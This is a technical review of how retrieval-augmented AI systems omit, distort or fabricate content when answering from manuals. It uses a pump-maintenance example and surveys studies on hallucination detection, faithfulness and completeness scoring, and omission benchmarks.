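| Tighten to 28 N·m | About 38% too loose on all other housings |
| Tighten to 28–45 N·m | Values that are wrong for every pump look acceptable |
| Tighten to 28 N·m, or 45 N·m for aluminium housings | Wrong for every pump |

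Every number in the four answers appears in the manual, so a program that checks only for that would pass them all. A useful check has to compare each value and its condition with the manual.

### How often summaries broaden a claim

The most detailed figures on lost qualifiers come from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The originals were 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones, and 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category instead of a specific or quantified group, put a result in the present tense, or made a recommendation.

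In one example, an abstract on dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, concluded that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety, which the original conclusion did not mention.

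Across all models, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in a summary as in the original abstract. The table shows results for the 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which had broad conclusions. The accuracy prompt was an instruction to the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Broad conclusions, simple prompt | Broad conclusions, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
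| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model in the table that received the prompt except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over the whole study, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, reduced the odds, which were 76% lower for summaries at a temperature of 0 than for those at 0.7.

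Medical experts did better than the models at the same task. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, taken together, as in the experts' summaries.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that newer models tended to do worse, but ChatGPT-4.5, the newest GPT model they tested, drew fewer broad conclusions than GPT-4 Turbo. They tested the newer models in March 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the tests with models from 2026.

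*SciZoom* (2026) reports that the use of hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8% in machine learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while the use of assertive words such as "prove" hardly changed. This fits the idea that models remove caution from text, but the evidence is indirect because it doesn't show which abstracts a model helped to write.

The percentages from Peters and Chin-Yee don't transfer to manuals. Two of their three criteria mean little there, because a manual already uses the present tense and tells people what to do. They count changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" as broadening, but a torque table has no equivalent. The dulaglutide summary is more relevant, because omitting the dose and duration is the same kind of edit as dropping "for aluminium housings". Their accuracy prompt was very general. A prompt that names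 what to preserve, such as every condition about housing material or accumulators, might work better, but they didn't test one.

### Accurate extracts that mislead

An answer can also mislead even when every sentence in it matches a source. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that this happens routinely with health questions. The researchers ran 178 searches on Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and had GPT-4o check the answers for specific problems.

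Some searches were about 13 diagnoses that are controversial in the medical literature. Both systems always mentioned the controversy when the query was just the name of the condition. When the query was about the condition's symptoms, which presupposes that the condition exists, Google mentioned the controversy in 56% of its answers and Perplexity in 69%.

Other searches concerned 28 medical procedures. Google gave figures on how common complications are for only 4% of queries about them, and Perplexity for 5%. Both also cited very different sources when asked why a procedure is safe than when asked why it is dangerous. Wong and colleagues divided the number of web pages cited in both answers by the number cited in either. This overlap averaged 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity.

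In one case, someone searching for advice on whether to have a double mastectomy was told that many patients choose it to avoid the cancer coming back. The answer omitted the source's caveat that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with particular genetic mutations.

Part of this argument also applies to manuals. A torque instruction can lose its exception, much as the mastectomy answer did, while the remaining text is still traceable to the source. Questions about machines can also contain unsafe assumptions. A user who asks which bolts to loosen first may be assuming that the pump is ready to open, and an accurate list of bolts would not correct that assumption.

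Other parts of Wong and colleagues' analysis don't apply to pump manuals. A manual has one publisher, so a system rarely has to weigh disputed diagnoses or advertisements against better sources. Patients need to know how rare a complication is to decide whether to have the procedure, but technicians have to bleed the accumulator however rarely it causes an injury. Wong and colleagues worry partly about needless fear, whereas the main danger with a pump is false reassurance.

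They also consider the objection that a system should return only what people ask for, because unrequested information clutters the answer and patronises experts. They reply that searchers tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe, and that specialists have their own tools. The objection is stronger for manuals, because many of their readers are trained technicians who may want only a torque value. But even that short answer needs both values and the housing condition. Respect for expertise doesn't justify leaving out section 2.4 when someone asks how to change the filter, since the system usually can't tell how much the user knows.

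### Filling gaps from general knowledge

Fabrication often starts with a gap in the retrieved text. If a user asks how long to wait before opening the pump and search misses section 2.4, the model may draw on what it learned about other pumps and write "wait 5 minutes for the pressure to drop". The system may then add a citation to the filter chapter, which makes the number look as if it came from the manufacturer.

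Fabrication is easier to catch than omission, but only for people who check the source. A technician who looks on the cited page for a five-minute wait that the answer invented won't find it, but has nothing to look up when the answer leaves a wait out.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) measures how often commercial RAG systems fill gaps like this. It uses knowledge-gap canaries, questions whose answers are known to be absent from the documents. It distinguishes a factual hallucination, which is a wrong answer, from a grounding violation, which is an answer the documents don't support, even if it happens to be right. A system commits a canary violation if it answers a canary question instead of declining.

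The document collection contains one saved web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions. The documents for 18 questions turned out not to contain the answer, and those questions were kept as canaries. Each system answered all the questions three times in August 2026, which gave 54 canary trials per system. Three models from different companies graded the answers with each system's identity hidden.

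| System | Underlying model | Canary violations | Violations that were factually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 |

In total, 29 of the 74 unsupported answers (39%) were wrong. The systems were wrong on only 2–3% of all the questions they answered. The questions were about public facts, so many of the missing answers were probably in the models' training data. The waiting time for one particular pump is much less likely to be there. For this reason, do Rosario and colleagues expect more fabrication on private documents, though they didn't test any.

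Ordinary accuracy hides these violations because it gives the same score, zero, to a wrong answer and an honest refusal. Gemini's system had the highest accuracy, 96.8%, partly because it almost never declined. Do Rosario and colleagues therefore also used a score that adds 1 for a correct answer, subtracts k for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. If a system has probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile when:

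p − k(1 − p) ≥ 0, which means p ≥ k/(k + 1)

With k = 4, a system should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. The score also counts every canary violation as a wrong answer. OpenAI's system came first on this measure and Gemini's came second. With k = 9, which raises the threshold to 90%, Gemini's came last of the three.

All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose system had the fewest violations, but its lead over OpenAI's is far too small to be meaningful with only 18 canary questions. Gemini's result is harder to dismiss because its 95% confidence interval, 90.2% to 99.7%, is well above the other two, and it was explicitly instructed to decline when the documents had no answer. However, the Gemini system used a fast model with reasoning at the lowest setting, so the result may not hold for Google's larger models.

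### Whether the context is sufficient

Canaries require someone to know in advance which answers are missing. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a test that needs only the question and the retrieved text. The text is sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. The answer doesn't have to be true, because the test concerns what the text supports. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly labelled 93% of 115 difficult cases as sufficient or insufficient.

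This definition works well for the question about the waiting time, because without section 2.4 the context supports no answer and is therefore insufficient. For "How do I change the filter?", the filter procedure alone provides a plausible answer, so a model applying the definition would probably call the context sufficient even though every safety instruction is missing. The test can therefore indicate that fabrication is likely, but it may not detect an omitted warning.

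Joren and colleagues used their labels to study answers to general-knowledge questions, many of which require combining several facts. The larger models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did well when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it was insufficient. They answered 35–62% of questions correctly with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues attribute this mostly to what the models had learned in training, but some questions had only two possible answers, and sometimes the context filled a gap in what the model knew.

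They also found that retrieval made models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. The figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. This may be because any related text makes a model more confident, whether or not it contains the answer.

A newer study, *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), found the opposite when it tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The document collection stopped at March 2025, and 300 of the questions concerned features that the game's wiki documented only later. Many of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, which gave 40 configurations. In 38 of them, a single round of retrieval significantly increased how often the model correctly acknowledged that it lacked the answer.

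The two results are compatible, because Joren and colleagues used questions that have known answers. Some of the drop in refusals in their study came from models that had found the answer. Thakur and colleagues looked separately at questions whose answers were in neither the documents nor, as far as they could establish, the models' training data. Their study is therefore better evidence on how retrieval affects fabrication when the answer is missing.

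More searching reduced the benefit, however. When models could request up to two more rounds of retrieval, 30 of the 40 configurations became significantly less likely to produce a response stating that the answer was missing. Such responses were also less common when models received ten chunks instead of five. This creates a trade-off for manuals, since retrieving more chunks and searching repeatedly are two of the main ways to recover missing warnings. Larger and newer models were no more reliable at indicating that an answer was missing.

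Thakur and colleagues also identify an especially troublesome form of fabrication they call premise denial. They asked Qwen3 32B how much protection copper horse armour gives in a game, when the retrieved pages covered only older materials. The correct answer was 4 points, but the model replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item in the game and would therefore provide 0 points.

Similarly, a pump user might ask how to bleed valve V3 when the search has missed section 2.4. The failed search could lead the model to state falsely that this pump has no such valve, and the user might then open a pressurised housing.

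### What legal research tools got wrong

The best-documented test of commercial RAG products in professional use comes from legal research. Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and had legal experts assess the answers by hand. They tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI between March 22 and April 22, 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research between May 23 and 27, 2024. Some of the companies had advertised their tools as avoiding hallucinations or giving hallucination-free citations.

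Of the three tools, Westlaw's hallucinated most often, on 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17%. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's tool about 42%. Ask Practical Law AI refused or gave an incomplete answer on 62% of the questions, and nearly half of its remaining answers contained a hallucination.

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if any of it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support the claim. Their rates therefore include distortions and answers based on overruled cases, as well as fabrication as defined here. They also chose difficult questions, some of which contained false assumptions, so the rates may be higher than in everyday use.

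Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, often when the retrieved documents seemed relevant and helpful, so better search would not have prevented many of those errors.

Westlaw's tool also gave the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Longer answers tend to contain more claims, and so more chances of an error. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 18% in an answer with ten claims and 33% in one with twenty. Longer answers also tend to omit less, so a developer who asks for more detail to recover missing warnings can expect more errors elsewhere in the answer.

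The rates describe products from early 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study doesn't cover CoCounsel or Protégé, which Westlaw and Lexis released in 2025. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three other legal tools and ChatGPT on 200 research questions. All four scored within four points of one another and outperformed a group of lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Legal research tools have probably improved, but *VLAIR* didn't test the market leaders, so it doesn't provide new rates for them.

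### Why a citation is not proof of support

Many of the false legal answers came with citations to real documents. Westlaw's tool cited *Doo v. Packwood* to support the claim that a restriction on opening a grocery store was potentially unenforceable, but the court had held the opposite. Magesh and colleagues call such claims misgrounded and consider them potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader has to open the source and understand it to find the mistake. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "legitimacy laundering" for the way retrieved documents lend authority to conclusions they don't justify.

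Some systems write a claim first and then look for a source to match it, which can produce a wrong citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool worked this way and also hid citations to overruled cases. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any source, which made the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check.

Even when a cited document supports the claim, the model may not have used it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of citations were to documents the model hadn't relied on. The model had instead drawn the claim from its general knowledge and then cited a document that supported it. This does no harm while the manual agrees with that knowledge. But if revision C raises the wait from 5 minutes to 10, the model could still answer 5 and cite the new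 page.

A citation also does little to distinguish good answers from bad ones. Do Rosario and colleagues looked at wrong answers to questions that their documents covered. Of the 64 from the CustomGPT.ai system, 98% cited sources, and all 70 from Gemini's system came with retrieved passages. Models can invent quotations as well as page numbers, even though quotations are more specific.

Citations in answers drawn from manuals are also weak because one reference often follows several claims. "Isolate the pump, wait 5 minutes and loosen the bolts (page 60)" makes three claims, but page 60 supports only the last. A reader who finds the bolt instruction there may assume that the page supports the rest as well. If the answer leaves out valve V3, no citation will lead the reader to section 2.4.

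## Scoring answers for support and completeness

A person or a program has to compare each claim in an answer with the text of the manual, because a citation alone doesn't show that the manual supports the claim. These comparisons give a faithfulness score. A completeness score requires a list of the facts that the answer should contain. The same answer can do well on one score and badly on the other.

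### Checking claims against the source

Claim checking became common in 2023. That year Sewon Min and colleagues published FActScore, which checks machine-written biographies, and Shahul Es and colleagues published RAGAS, a set of automatic scores for RAG systems. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, describe FActScore's method as "decompose-then-verify", and RAGAS measures faithfulness in a similar way:

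1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each making a single statement.
2. A model compares each claim with the retrieved text and decides whether the text supports it.
3. A program divides the number of supported claims by the total.

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the answer

Answer B from the pump example contains six claims. The manual supports five and contradicts the sixth, the 2-minute wait, so B scores 5/6, or 83%. Answer A contains three claims: isolate the pump, lock out the supply and tighten the bolts to 45 N·m. All three are in the manual, so A scores 3/3.

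People mostly agree on how to split a text into claims. Annotators in *VISTA* (2025) edited machine-made lists of claims from dialogues, and their lists overlapped with a mean F1 of 0.86, though starting from the same draft probably helped. A more serious problem is that splitting can lose the relation between two claims. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that extracted facts often lack relations of time or contingency. Suppose a manual says to wait 10 minutes and then loosen the bolts, but an answer gives these steps in the reverse order, which is dangerous. The answer still scores 100% because both steps are in the manual. A checker for manuals should treat the order of steps as a separate claim.

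Padding also raises the score. If answer B had 14 more correct statements about filters, its faithfulness would rise to 19/20, or 95%, but the user would still open the pump after 2 minutes.

### How well detectors find unsupported content

To measure how reliable these checks are, researchers need answers in which people have already marked the errors. RAGTruth, published by Niu and colleagues in 2024, is a widely used collection of these. Its test set has 2,700 responses, split equally between answering questions, summarising news articles and turning structured data into text. According to *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026), RAGTruth has four types of error: evident and subtle conflicts with the source, and evident and subtle additions with no basis in it. The conflicts correspond to distortions and the additions to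 fabrications. There is no type for omissions, so a detector could get a perfect score on RAGTruth without being able to catch a missing warning.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports results for a detector made by training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on RAGTruth's own examples. The detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 responses, and 740 of these (80.8%) contained unsupported content. It missed about 200 other faulty responses, just over a fifth of all the faulty ones.

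*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. It compares several detectors, including an LLM judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model) and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained for the task. It also introduces a benchmark, TRIVIA+, with much longer source texts. The table shows F1, which here combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty answers that the detector flags) and has a maximum of 1.

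| Test data | LLM judge | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, errors written on request | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| TRIVIA+, source under 1,000 characters | 0.712 | 0.725 |
| TRIVIA+, source over 5,000 characters | 0.621 | 0.504 |

On RAGTruth, the judge caught 86% of the faulty answers, but fewer than half of the answers it flagged were faulty. A technician who sees that many false alarms will probably start ignoring them.

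The errors in the HaluEval row come from a model instructed to write wrong answers, and such errors are much easier to detect than natural ones. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) found the same pattern with a different kind of detector, which separated HaluEval's errors from correct answers almost perfectly but reached an F1 of only 0.717 on RAGTruth. A team that tests its checker by planting errors in pump answers will probably overestimate how well it detects natural errors.

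Long sources matter too, because most RAG systems give the model more than 5,000 characters, which is only about two 400-word chunks. People also found the task difficult. After two rounds of training, Chen and colleagues' annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% when two agreed.

Newer judges may well do better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It's also unclear how well these figures apply to manuals. One older benchmark, DelucionQA, takes its questions from a car manual, but Chen and colleagues excluded it because they considered it too narrow.

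### Checking for required facts

Completeness scoring works in the opposite direction. Someone first writes down the facts that an adequate answer to the question must contain. A checker then looks for each one in the answer, and a program divides the number present by the total:

completeness = required facts present / all required facts

A fact counts as present only if the answer states it correctly, so an answer that gives the wait as 2 minutes gets no credit for that fact. Answer A contains three of the six required facts and scores 50%, while Answer B contains five and scores 83%. A team that compared the answers on faithfulness alone would choose A, which leaves out both the wait and the instruction to bleed valve V3.

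Researchers have scored texts against lists of facts for more than 20 years. In 2003 Ellen Voorhees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described a method for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test their systems on shared tasks. A NIST assessor listed "information nuggets", facts that a response either contains or doesn't, and marked as vital those that a good response had to contain.

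A year later Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method for summaries, which Reiter describes as an early way of checking for required content. Several people summarise the same text, and each fact gets a weight equal to the number of summaries that include it. This weighting makes sense for news but could be dangerous for a manual, because a warning that only one of four writers included would get the lowest weight.

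TREC returned to nuggets in 2024 for its RAG track, a shared task in which systems answered 301 questions from a collection of web pages, in at most 400 words each. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had GPT-4o write up to 30 nuggets per question from the relevant documents and label each one "vital" or "okay", meaning useful but optional. For some questions, NIST assessors then edited the list, which took them about an hour per question. A model or an assessor marked each nugget as fully, partly or not supported by the answer. The main score counts only vital nuggets and gives no credit for partial matches:

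V = vital nuggets fully present / all vital nuggets

Pradeep and colleagues point out that this score doesn't measure hallucination. An answer could contain every vital nugget along with ten fabricated steps and still get full marks, so answers need separate scores for completeness and faithfulness.

The score can also depend heavily on who writes the list and who checks it. One question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, the Atlantic trade in enslaved people and goods. When GPT-4o wrote the list and did the checking, it found four of the nine vital nuggets (44%) in one system's answer. When an assessor edited the list and did the checking, the same answer contained one of six (17%). Both lists included the fact that rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. The answer mentioned transport to the coast but no forts, and GPT-4o marked the fact as present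 while the assessor marked it as missing. A checker for pump answers will likewise have to decide whether "release the pressure" is enough when the answer doesn't mention V3 or 0 bar.

Differences between automatic and human scores tend to average out over many questions. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) compares fully automatic scores with scores from assessors who edited the lists of facts and checked the answers. The two methods ranked the competing systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.887, where 1 means identical rankings. On individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.490. It rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o checked the answers against the human-edited lists. The study describes the fully automatic method as "inadequate" for examining individual answers. For manuals, this suggests having people write the fact lists and using a model to check answers against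 them.

However, a model can score answers higher than human assessors do. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 20 submissions on 22 broad questions. Assessors and GPT-4.1 each checked the answers against the same edited nuggets. All 20 submissions scored higher with GPT-4.1, and the one that did best with the assessors rose from 39% to 48%. In the 2024 comparison, GPT-4o was somewhat stricter than the assessors, so the error can go in either direction. Anyone who relies on a model for checking should compare a sample of its decisions with a person's.

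The best human-checked score, 39%, is low, but it comes from wide-ranging questions with a 400-word answer limit and may have little bearing on maintenance procedures. A second TREC score measures the share of a question's subtopics that an answer covers, where covering a subtopic means fully containing at least one of its nuggets. The submission that contained 39% of the vital facts covered 70% of the subtopics. If "before opening the pump" were a subtopic, an answer that mentioned only isolation would cover it.

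### Giving hazards more weight

Neither basic score distinguishes a missing warning from a missing detail. Wanner and colleagues demonstrated this by altering answers to 6,733 questions. For each question, a model made two versions of a normal answer, one with the most important fact removed and one with that fact falsified. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the shortened answer still described his role as a warrior and spiritual figure but no longer mentioned the Apache.

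The average FActScore, which measures the share of claims that are correct, was about the same for original and shortened answers, and only 5–7% lower for falsified ones. On open-ended questions, the shortened answers had nearly a third fewer claims than the originals, with an average of about 20 against 29.

One remedy is to weight the facts by importance. TREC's organisers also calculated a version of their score in which vital nuggets count 1 and optional ones 0.5. In the pump example, all six facts are required, but the four safety instructions matter most. If each safety instruction counts 3 and each torque value counts 1, the maximum score is 4 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 14. Answer A has two safety instructions and one torque value, so it scores 7. Answer B has three safety instructions and both torque values, so it scores 11.

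| Score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 3/3 (100%) | 5/6 (83%) |
| Completeness | 3/6 (50%) | 5/6 (83%) |
| Weighted completeness | 7/14 (50%) | 11/14 (79%) |
| Every hazard fact right | Fail | Fail |

Weighting changes surprisingly little. A's score stays the same and B's falls by only five points, although B would have the user open the pump after a fifth of the prescribed wait. Heavier weights don't solve the problem. If each safety instruction has weight w, an answer with exactly one of them wrong scores:

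(3w + 2) / (4w + 2)

This is always more than 3/4, however large w is. With ten safety instructions instead of four, it would always be more than 9/10. An average therefore can't represent a rule that one wrong hazard fact makes the answer unacceptable.

Wanner and colleagues propose two yes-or-no checks. One flags an answer if any vital fact is missing, and the other flags it if any vital claim is unsupported. Applied to the safety instructions, this means an answer passes only if every hazard fact is present and correct. Answer A fails because it omits the wait and the V3 instruction, and answer B fails because it gives the wrong wait.

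The rule is strict because one wrong hazard fact fails the whole answer. If a system gets each of four hazard facts right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it passes on only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of questions. The pass rate is a fair description of the risk to the user, but it doesn't show whether a failed answer was nearly right. It makes sense to use the rule to decide whether a system is fit for use, and the weighted score to see whether changes are improving it.

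Commercial tools have started to score critical facts separately. LatticeFlow's *RAG Recall (Critical Information)* measures completeness only on questions whose answers carry legal, financial or safety risks. In its example, a user asks who can get a refund and by when, and the answer scores 0.5 because it omits the 90-day deadline. This test is useful, but the refund user asked for the deadline, whereas the pump user asked about a filter and doesn't know to ask about a wait. A model writes LatticeFlow's questions to target critical facts, so they may often hint at those facts, as the refund question does.

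### Who decides what is required

Weights and rules both depend on judgement. The 28 N·m torque counts as an ordinary fact above, but if overtightening can crack an aluminium housing that later holds pressure, the torque belongs with the hazards. Reiter argues that identifying key content takes knowledge of the subject and of what matters to the user in context.

Knowledge of the subject can help a reader find errors in an answer. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had NASA researchers assess a RAG system's answers about papers the researchers had written. One question asked how a team had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The expert called the answer "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the main early test, where the team learned most of its lessons about improving the array. A model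 developer who read the same answer also noticed that it lacked crucial information, but missed an error in the order of the tests. The researchers disagreed about which errors were most important.

In *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026), pairs of annotators marked the important statements in documents and agreed on 93% of all statements. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because about 90% of the statements were unimportant. Two people who each marked a random 10% would agree on 82% of statements (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.65. Some disagreements arose only because the annotators marked different statements that were equivalent.

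Raters seem to agree more when they check answers against a list of facts. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors checked conclusions written by AI systems. Their agreement was moderate on whether the source supported each claim (kappa 0.52), but substantial on whether the conclusions contained the listed facts. According to the study, experts can also disagree for legitimate reasons, such as different priorities.

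Manuals already mark many hazards with signal words, so the people writing the list could reasonably start with every safety message that applies to the task. A safety engineer and a technician would then review the list separately, and any fact that either considers a hazard would stay on it. This would make some answers longer than necessary, but that is a smaller problem than a missing warning.

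Having a model write the list is quicker but riskier, because reviewers may not notice what it left out. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested this by giving model reviewers answer keys for a vocabulary task, some with wrong entries added and some with correct ones removed. Two Qwen2.5 models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries, but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger model caught 38% of the missing entries but proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every key that was already correct. These are 2024 models, and the task has little to do with machinery, but the result is a good reason to write the list from the manual instead of approving a model's draft.

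The list of required facts also has to cover text that the search missed. Suppose the search misses section 2.4 and a program builds the list from the retrieved chunks. The list will contain only the two torque values, so an answer with both scores 2/2 even though it has two of the six facts the user needs. Joshi and colleagues, whose audit looks for evidence of missing documents, make the same criticism of RAGAS and similar tools, which score an answer against the text the search returned. TREC reduces the problem by drawing nuggets from documents that many systems found, but a company with one system can't do this. A manufacturer can instead have someone build the list by reading the whole manual, which is slow but only necessary once for each question and edition.

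### Completeness as the share of questions answered

Some researchers use "completeness" to mean something different. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (Kazemi, Saad and colleagues, 2026) tests a RAG system that extracts environmental, social and governance (ESG) figures, such as emissions and staff numbers, from company reports. The paper's basic measure of completeness is the share of questions that get a usable response. A response counts as usable if it isn't blank, an error message or a refusal, and has the right form, such as at least one digit when the question asks for a number.

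They made this choice because writing reference answers for the full collection of 14,389 documents would have taken months. On 29 questions about each of 300 reports, larger chunks and a larger k raised completeness from 48.7% to 73.2%. However, they say that a confident wrong answer scores 100%. Both pump answers would get full marks, and so would an instruction to tighten the bolts to 900 N·m.

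A small audit shows how far this measure can be from accuracy. Three other models checked 30 answers from the recommended settings against passages from the reports and reached a consensus on 25. Of those 25, they judged 6 correct, 3 partly correct and 10 incorrect, and could not verify 6. The models also checked 15 other questions that at least half of the tested settings had answered. They reached a consensus on 12, and for 8 of those 12 they concluded that the report didn't contain the information. The models saw only selected passages, so some of their verdicts may be wrong.

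The rise in completeness may therefore include some fabrication. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro's *Minecraft* study found that models were less likely to acknowledge a missing answer when they received more chunks. Anyone comparing products for use with manuals needs to know what a completeness figure includes.

### Research on omission since 2025

Faithfulness has received much more attention than completeness, as Reiter's counts of 2025 conference papers showed. The gap was smaller in an early 2024 copy of the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, which had about five times as many papers on hallucination as on omission. Reiter suspects researchers prefer the problem that is easier to study. The counts probably exaggerate the neglect of completeness, since a search for "omission" can miss work that uses the terms "recall" or "coverage", as TREC's does.

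More work has appeared since. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), from November, describes a way to detect an omission by altering the source instead of searching the answer. For the pump, a program would change the wait in section 2.4 from 10 minutes to, say, 20. It would then calculate how probable the same answer is, according to a language model, given each version of the text:

change = log P(answer | original text) − log P(answer | altered text)

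If the answer states the 10-minute wait, changing the wait to 20 minutes in the text should make the answer much less probable. If the answer never mentions the wait, the change should have little effect. The method was designed for summaries, and it still needs a list because someone has to choose which facts to alter. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes from August, also relies on a list and found that judges recover more omissions when they check whether each listed fact is present than when they look for whatever is missing.

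## Whether automated reviewers notice omissions

Models are much worse at noticing what an answer leaves out than at spotting content that shouldn't be there. They do better when they have specific facts to look for, but listing the required facts for every question takes longer than giving a model the relevant pages of the pump manual and a finished answer, and asking what is missing.

### Finding deleted lines

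Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested an easy version of noticing omissions in *AbsenceBench*. They deleted about 10% of the lines from a text, gave a model both versions and asked it to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tests used poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. The average input was only about 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could have found every missing line.

The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for five of the 14 models.

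| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Three models also had to find lines that the researchers had inserted. They scored about 99.5 on poems, compared with 30 to 74 when finding deleted lines. The inserted lines came from Harry Potter and probably stood out in a poem, which may explain some of the gap. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for pump answers, where the only omission may be a single instruction.

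Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input influences the model's next step. In the standard formula, the weight on the j-th token is:

weight_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · k_i / √d)

Here q is a vector for what the model is currently processing, k_j is a "key" vector for the j-th token, and d is the dimension of these vectors. A deleted line has no tokens in the edited text, so it has no keys there and can't receive any weight. The model can find the deletion only by checking each line of the original for a counterpart in the edited text.

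To test this explanation, they left a marker wherever they had deleted a line. The average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help a human reader too. A reviewer of pump answers can't add such markers without already knowing what is missing.

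The benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranks 2025 models highest. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) proposes a standard format for describing benchmarks and reruns several of them. In its rerun of this one, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. The first full run had gone badly on long prompts, so the researchers got these scores by rerunning it in batches, checking that no rows were missing or out of order, and repeating the faulty batches.

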